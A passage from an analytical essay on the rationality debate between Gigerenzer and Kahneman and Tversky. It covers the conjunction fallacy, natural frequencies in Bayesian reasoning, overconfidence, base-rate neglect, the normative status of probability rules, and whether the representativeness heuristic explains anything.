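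Gigerenzer was right that no student in the separate groups broke the conjunction rule. But at least one group misjudged a frequency, in the direction that representativeness predicts. If more than 50 of the women are feminist bank tellers, then more than 50 are bank tellers, and "13–20" is too low. The group that saw both categories is better evidence of what people can do when they can see how the categories are related, and about a third of that group still broke the rule.

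### Overconfidence and what Gigerenzer had claimed

The dispute over overconfidence was similar. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting had reported in 1991 that people who were too confident in their individual answers could estimate accurately how many they had got right. Kahneman and Tversky cited a study by May in which people answered 72% of the questions correctly. Their average confidence in each answer was 81%, nine points too high, but they estimated that they had got only 63% right, nine points too low. Gigerenzer's theory predicts underestimates when experimenters choose the questions in certain ways, so May's result contradicts only the claim that the bias disappears whenever people judge frequencies.

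The two sides also disputed whether Gigerenzer had ever expected the errors to disappear when people judge frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky said he had made an "unqualified claim" and wrote that frequencies were no "panacea against base-rate neglect". Gigerenzer called this a "curious distortion" and complained that they cited no passage in which he said that all frequency judgments were valid. His 1991 chapter partly supports him. In it, he claimed that rewording could bring illusions back as well as remove them. He was describing what controls the errors and did not promise a cure. He and Hoffrage also set out conditions under which frequencies would not help.

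But Gigerenzer often left out the conditions when he summarised his results. He called the chapter *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, and in his 1996 commentary on Koehler he wrote that frequency representations make various illusions "largely disappear". Kahneman and Tversky were wrong to say that his claim was unqualified, but it was fair of them to answer statements like these by citing large errors in frequency judgments. Even in the successes Gigerenzer listed in his reply, between a quarter and a half of the answers to Bayesian problems were wrong.

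### Later tests

Ralph Hertwig, who worked with Gigerenzer, later settled part of the dispute with Kahneman by experiment. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they used a method they called adversarial collaboration, in which the two opponents agreed on the tests in advance and ran them with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, and he proposed "who are" and "and are" as clearer wordings. Asking for counts was not enough to eliminate the conjunction errors with any of the wordings. The errors disappeared with Hertwig's phrases once the experimenters also removed the unrelated items from the list, which made the comparison easier to see. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant.

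*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, had mixed results. The conjunction effect appeared again for Linda but not for James, another fictional person, according to the entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The experimenters found no support for Hertwig's idea that the wording was ambiguous.

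Psychologists also kept arguing about why counts help. Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, argued that counts help because they show how sets fit inside one another, an explanation they traced to Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 article. For example, the infected people who test positive are part of the group who test positive, which is part of the group tested. If so, anything else that makes these relations clear should also help, and counts that hide them should not.

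Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez had tested this in 2001 by writing probabilities as chances. In their problem, a person has 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. Three of those 4 chances go with a positive test, and so do 12 of the other 96, so a person who tests positive has 3 chances out of 15 of being infected. When they asked for this answer directly, 8% of participants were right, compared with 43% when they asked how many chances there were of a positive test and how many of those went with the infection. When the problem used counts of people instead of chances, the same change in the question raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 58%. Nobody solved the problem when the counts came from separate samples, so that the sets did not fit together.

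A defender of natural frequencies can object that "4 chances out of 100" is effectively a count. That objection is harder to apply to another experiment that Barbey and Sloman describe. Sloman and colleagues kept the single-event probabilities but added a diagram of circles within circles, and 48% of participants found the answer. This result is evidence against a mental mechanism that works only with counts. It does not undermine Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's point about arithmetic, because natural frequencies are nested sets and do make the calculation shorter.

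The size of the benefit varied widely. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found no reliable difference between counts and probabilities in 2000. Sloman and colleagues repeated Cosmides and Tooby's experiment in 2003 and got a smaller effect, and in another attempt only 31% of people solved the problem with counts. Barbey and Sloman note that scores were higher when experimenters paid their participants and recruited them at selective universities. Counts do help people with medical training. In another study by Gigerenzer, which Barbey and Sloman describe, 48 physicians gave the Bayesian answer in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues found much the same with medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015). In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016),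 McDowell and Jacobs set out to combine twenty years of such studies in a meta-analysis, and they published it in full in 2017.

| Study | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | 12% | 76% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 16% | 46% |
| Evans and colleagues | 24% | 35% |
| Sloman and colleagues | 20% | 51% |
| Hoffrage and colleagues | 7% | 45% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

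The best single estimate of the effect comes from the meta-analysis, in which counts made people about six times as likely to find the answer, but about three quarters still failed. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied what people do wrong with counts in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Many of their participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then tried the harder calculation.

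## Which rules count as norms, and whether the heuristics explain anything

Asking for counts changes how many people break the rules of probability, but it does not settle whether people should follow those rules. Gigerenzer devoted much of his 1996 reply to that question. He thought that Kahneman and Tversky's norms, the rules they used to tell errors from correct answers, were too narrow, and that their heuristics were too vague to explain anything.

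### Probabilities of single events

Gigerenzer repeated his 1991 point that frequentists do not apply probability theory to single events. He did not mind others doing so, but he objected to making this the standard for participants in experiments.

Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" because they thought it left no standard for judgments about single events. They argued that it is surely a mistake to give a probability of 0.99 to both an event and its opposite, or to think that someone is more likely to die within a week than within a year.

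The first example suggests that some rule governs single events, but not that all of probability theory does. The second is closer to the Linda problem because it needs no numbers. A frequentist cannot say how likely one man is to die this week, but in any group that includes him, the share who die within a week cannot exceed the share who die within a year. Likewise, no group of women contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The choice of reference class can change a base rate tenfold, but the conjunction rule holds for every class. A frequentist could refuse to answer the question about Linda, but would have no reason to rank the statements as most people did.

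Gigerenzer replied with the example of a patient on the verge of death. A sensible person might say that this patient is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking the choice to be between the coming week and the rest of the year. If the chances are 80% for the coming week and 15% for the rest of the year, that person is right and breaks no rule, because neither period includes the other. Taken literally, "within a year" includes the coming week, so the figures are 80% and 95%, and the conjunction rule holds. An experimenter could easily misread the answer, but the case is not an exception to the rule.

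Kahneman and Tversky also observed that the public does not share the frequentists' reluctance to talk about single events. Gigerenzer found it puzzling that they used people's intuitions to defend a standard they said those intuitions violate. But people can accept a rule and still break it, as they do when they add up a bill wrongly.

Kahneman and Tversky's last example was a bet from their 1983 article. An experimenter rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Participants choose a sequence of colours and win $25 if it turns up anywhere in the 20 rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a G in front, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. Yet 65% of participants chose the second, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. Choosing it cut their chance of winning from about 12.5% to about 8%.

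The bet is the hardest of these examples for Gigerenzer to answer, because it does not depend on what "probable" means and frequentists accept probabilities for rolls of a die. He replied that in Fiedler's study these errors, too, largely disappeared when people judged frequencies. Asking for frequencies may be a good way to prevent the mistake, but that is no reason to think the bettors were right.

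In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000), the philosopher Peter Vranas tried to clarify Gigerenzer's position. According to Vranas, Gigerenzer did not deny that there were standards for judging single events, but thought that anyone who claimed such standards had to defend them, because so many statisticians were frequentists. Gigerenzer did not explicitly reject the label "normative agnosticism" in his 1996 reply, but he did in a private communication to Vranas in 1999.

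Vranas did not think that the popularity of frequentism created any such duty, but he offered a defence anyway, using what philosophers call a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone is 20% confident that Linda is a bank teller and 50% confident that she is a feminist bank teller. They should think it fair to sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if she is a bank teller, and to buy one for 50 cents that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. If they do both, they lose money whatever Linda turns out to be.

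Vranas also cited a theorem about accuracy that James Joyce had proved in 1998. If a person's degrees of confidence break the rules of probability, some other set that obeys them is closer to the truth in every possible case. For example, one can measure error by scoring each statement as 1 if true and 0 if false, squaring the distance between the confidence and the score, and adding the results for the two statements. Changing both figures to 35% then reduces the error in every case.

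| What Linda is | Result of the two bets | Error at 20% and 50% | Error at 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | −$0.30 | 0.89 | 0.845 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | −$1.30 | 0.89 | 0.545 |
| Not a bank teller | −$0.30 | 0.29 | 0.245 |

Vranas's remaining argument derives the rules of probability from conditions on rational preferences. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

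Gigerenzer later questioned whether such inconsistencies do any harm. In *The rationality wars* (2024), he reports that he, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig found more than 100 studies in which people's preferences broke this last condition, but no evidence that anyone lost money by trading in circles. They also found no evidence that violating the conjunction rule causes real-world harm. These findings are a good reason not to blame social problems on the conjunction fallacy, but they are a weaker reply to Vranas. He had already conceded that a clever opponent could exploit inconsistent people but might never do so, and his accuracy argument does not need an opponent.

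### What "probable" and "and" mean

Kahneman and Tversky said that only two of the 12 biases in their 1974 summary involved single-event probabilities. Gigerenzer counted 13 biases and found single-event examples in five. On either count, the objection to single-event probabilities does not apply to most of the biases. But Gigerenzer complained that Kahneman and Tversky had ignored his wider objection to "content-blind" norms, which experimenters apply without examining what a problem is about.

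Gigerenzer's main example was the Linda problem. Participants can give the standard answer without reading the description of Linda, as long as they take "probable" to mean mathematical probability and "and" to mean the logical "and". In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean "plausible", and "and" can indicate the order of events. Gigerenzer (2001) points out in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* that getting married and having a baby is not the same as having a baby and getting married.

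In 1996 Gigerenzer cited studies suggesting that 20–50% of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she was not a feminist. Another 10–20% seemed to read the longer statement, that she is a bank teller and a feminist, as "If Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist." People who read the statements either way can judge the longer one more probable without breaking the conjunction rule.

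Tversky and Kahneman had tested the first of these readings in 1983. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. With this wording, 57% of participants judged the feminist bank teller more likely, compared with 85% with the original wording. This misreading may explain about a third of the errors.

Testing how people understood "probable" is harder. Gigerenzer argued that the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were about mathematical probability, so participants reasonably looked for another meaning. He and Hertwig asked people to paraphrase the task for someone else. Those asked to judge probabilities mostly used words like "plausible" and "conceivable", while those asked to estimate counts mostly used mathematical terms.

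Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, replied that the description of Linda was relevant to other statements on the list, such as that she was active in the feminist movement. That is true of the longer versions of the problem, but the 85% figure came from a version with only two statements. The health survey in British Columbia is a better answer to Gigerenzer, because most respondents broke the conjunction rule even though the question asked for percentages and did not depend on the meaning of "probable".

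Vranas also distinguished saying that a rule holds everywhere from applying it without checking the facts. The rule against murder holds everywhere, but one must find out whether a death was an accident before accusing the killer of breaking it. Similarly, people's confidence in the two statements about Linda should obey the conjunction rule, even if they told the experimenter something other than how confident they were.

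This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Gigerenzer's reply to Vranas begins with a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% probability of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Gigerenzer concluded that statements about single events cause problems because they do not specify a reference class. Vranas called this a failure of communication. The story is a good reason to give patients counts, but it does not show that a patient's degrees of confidence may break the rules of probability.

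Gigerenzer had a better case on overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky defended calibration, the rule that people should be right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. They argued that a patient would be upset to learn that a surgeon who was 99% confident of a recovery was right only 75% of the time. Gigerenzer replied that measured overconfidence depends a lot on which questions people get. Many people asked whether Rome or New York is further south will wrongly choose Rome because it is warmer, and an experimenter who favours such questions can make anyone look overconfident. He cited a review of 130 studies by Peter Juslin and colleagues, in which overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that sampled their questions at random.

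These results suggest that experimenters had exaggerated people's overconfidence about general knowledge. Vranas still thought calibration was the right standard. He asked whether Gigerenzer would be happy with a surgeon who was overconfident only in cases where recovery looked certain but was unlikely.

### Do researchers neglect base rates too?

Gigerenzer ended his commentary on Koehler by accusing researchers of a double standard. They criticised participants for neglecting base rates, but analysed the results with significance tests, which do not use base rates either. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, without taking into account how probable that hypothesis was beforehand.

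Some philosophers have even claimed that classical statistics, which includes significance testing, is committed to the base-rate fallacy. Colin Howson argued this using a disease test much like the one in Cosmides and Tooby's problem. A healthy person is unlikely to test positive, so it seems a classical statistician should conclude that someone who does is ill, although the probability of illness is only about 2%.

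Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, rejects this argument because classical statisticians do not recommend a significance test in such a case. They developed these tests for hypotheses with no known base rate. When they know how common a disease is and have picked a person at random, they too use Bayes' rule.

This answers most of Gigerenzer's charge. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the descriptions were drawn at random from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, so a classical statistician would have used the base rate too. But nobody draws psychological hypotheses at random from a collection in which a known share are true, so the experimenters had no comparable base rate to neglect. The charge is stronger for the cab problem. Its text does not state that the cab in the accident was a random one, so a classical statistician could reasonably hesitate to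 use the fleet sizes. Gigerenzer was also right that researchers who don't use Bayes' rule in their own work should not treat it as the only sound way to learn from evidence.

### Whether representativeness explains anything

Gigerenzer complained that the heuristics could explain almost any result. If people give a base rate too little weight, a psychologist can say that they judged by representativeness. If they give it too much weight, the psychologist can say that they anchored on it, meaning that they started from the base rate and adjusted too little. He compared such explanations to the joke in Molière that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormitive properties".

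Kahneman and Tversky replied that they did not need to define representativeness in advance, because experimenters could measure it. They did so in outcome-ranking experiments, such as the study of Tom W., a graduate student whose field people had to guess. One group ranked the fields by probability and another ranked them by similarity, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly.

The experiment could have come out differently, because people who relied on base rates would have ranked the largest fields as the most probable. The similarity rankings also came from different people, so Kahneman and Tversky did not fit representativeness to the answers afterwards. Gigerenzer's charge is therefore wrong for this kind of problem.

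But rankings do not show how much people rely on representativeness. If people relied on nothing else, the two groups in the lawyer–engineer experiment should have given the same average judgment, but their averages differed slightly. Kahneman and Tversky could say that people relied mostly on representativeness, but their theory did not predict a difference of five points rather than none or fifteen. Birnbaum's averaging formula predicts the size of such differences once the researcher has estimated the weights.

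The rankings for Tom W. may also agree for another reason. If participants took "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "typical", those who ranked the fields by probability answered nearly the same question as those who ranked them by similarity. The bets on the die are better evidence for representativeness, because people chose the sequence that looked right even though it lowered their chance of a prize.

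Gigerenzer wanted models that spelled out each step of a judgment. He and Daniel Goldstein had one in press, for problems such as deciding which of two cities is larger. In its simplest step, someone who has heard of only one of the cities chooses that one. Suppose this choice is right 80% of the time, and people who have heard of both cities are right 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of 50 cities out of 100, and guesses when both are unfamiliar, will then be right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who has heard of all 100. The prediction that knowing less can help is surprising, and an experiment could refute it.

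But this model does not explain the answers about Linda or Tom W. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) pointed out in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that the evolutionary psychologists, including, in their view, Gigerenzer, had no detailed theory of the errors people make.

Both sides returned to the issue in their postscripts. Kahneman and Tversky compared their heuristics with the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that people see similar shapes as a group. Psychologists find these rules useful even though the rules do not specify what people will see in every figure. Gigerenzer asked what anyone could build on the heuristics "without first daring to be precise". He thought an indeterminate theory might be worse than a wrong one, because nobody can disprove or improve it.

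The comparison with Gestalt rules is fair for problems like Tom W., where researchers can measure the match between a person and a type beforehand. It does not resolve Gigerenzer's example of two heuristics that lead to opposite errors, because the researcher still has to know which one people will use. In 2024, Gigerenzer recalled giving a talk at Stanford in 1990, after which Tversky said publicly that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations. This is an opponent's memory of a heated discussion, and Tversky was no longer alive to dispute it.

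In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick made the theory more definite. They proposed that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one instead, usually without noticing, and called this attribute substitution. People asked how probable it is that Tom W. studies computer science, for example, report how much he resembles a computer scientist. This happens when the answer to the hard question does not come readily to mind, the answer to a related question does, and the person does not correct it. Anchoring no longer counted as a heuristic of this kind, because an anchor does not replace one question with another. The new account is more specific about when people will use representativeness, as Gigerenzer had demanded, but it still does not predict how much weight they will give a base rate.

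### How much the two sides disagreed

Samuels and colleagues argued that most of the dispute came from exaggeration on both sides. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence showed that people often make mistakes with probability, but not that all their methods for reasoning about it are faulty. Gigerenzer could not consistently deny the mistakes, because he claimed that counts improve people's reasoning, which is possible only if that reasoning was flawed without them.

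Gigerenzer replied in 2024 that they had "missed the very point" by treating the dispute as one about how often people reason well, when it was about what counts as reasoning well. His reply works for the Linda problem, where stating the problem in counts may simply make the question clearer, but not for the medical problems, because he and Hoffrage scored the answers by Bayes' rule, as Kahneman and Tversky would have done.

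Gigerenzer continued the argument about norms in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), where he accuses researchers of finding biases where there are none. One of his examples is the belief that heads-heads-tails is more likely than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists have treated this as an error because the two are equally likely in three tosses of a coin. But in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears in 4 of the 16 possible series and heads-heads-heads in only 3, so people who have the longer series in mind are right. The same defence would not help people who bet on GRGRRR, because RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does.

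Later philosophical work has tried to identify more exactly what such disagreements are about. Calderisi's *On the Reality of the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2024) logically reconstructs the base-rate debate. Calderisi's thesis, *Rationality and reasoning* (2025), argues for deciding case by case whether people are irrational, using a method that Vincenzo Crupi and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 2014. Crupi and Girotto treated the charge of irrationality as an argument whose premises critics can attack separately. One premise is that a particular theory is the right standard. Frequentists deny this premise when Kahneman and Tversky apply probability theory to the Linda problem. The charge also depends on translating the problem into the theory's terms. Birnbaum questioned this step when he doubted that the witness in the cab problem would be as accurate on the street as in the court's test. His objection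 changes only the numbers that go into Bayes' rule.
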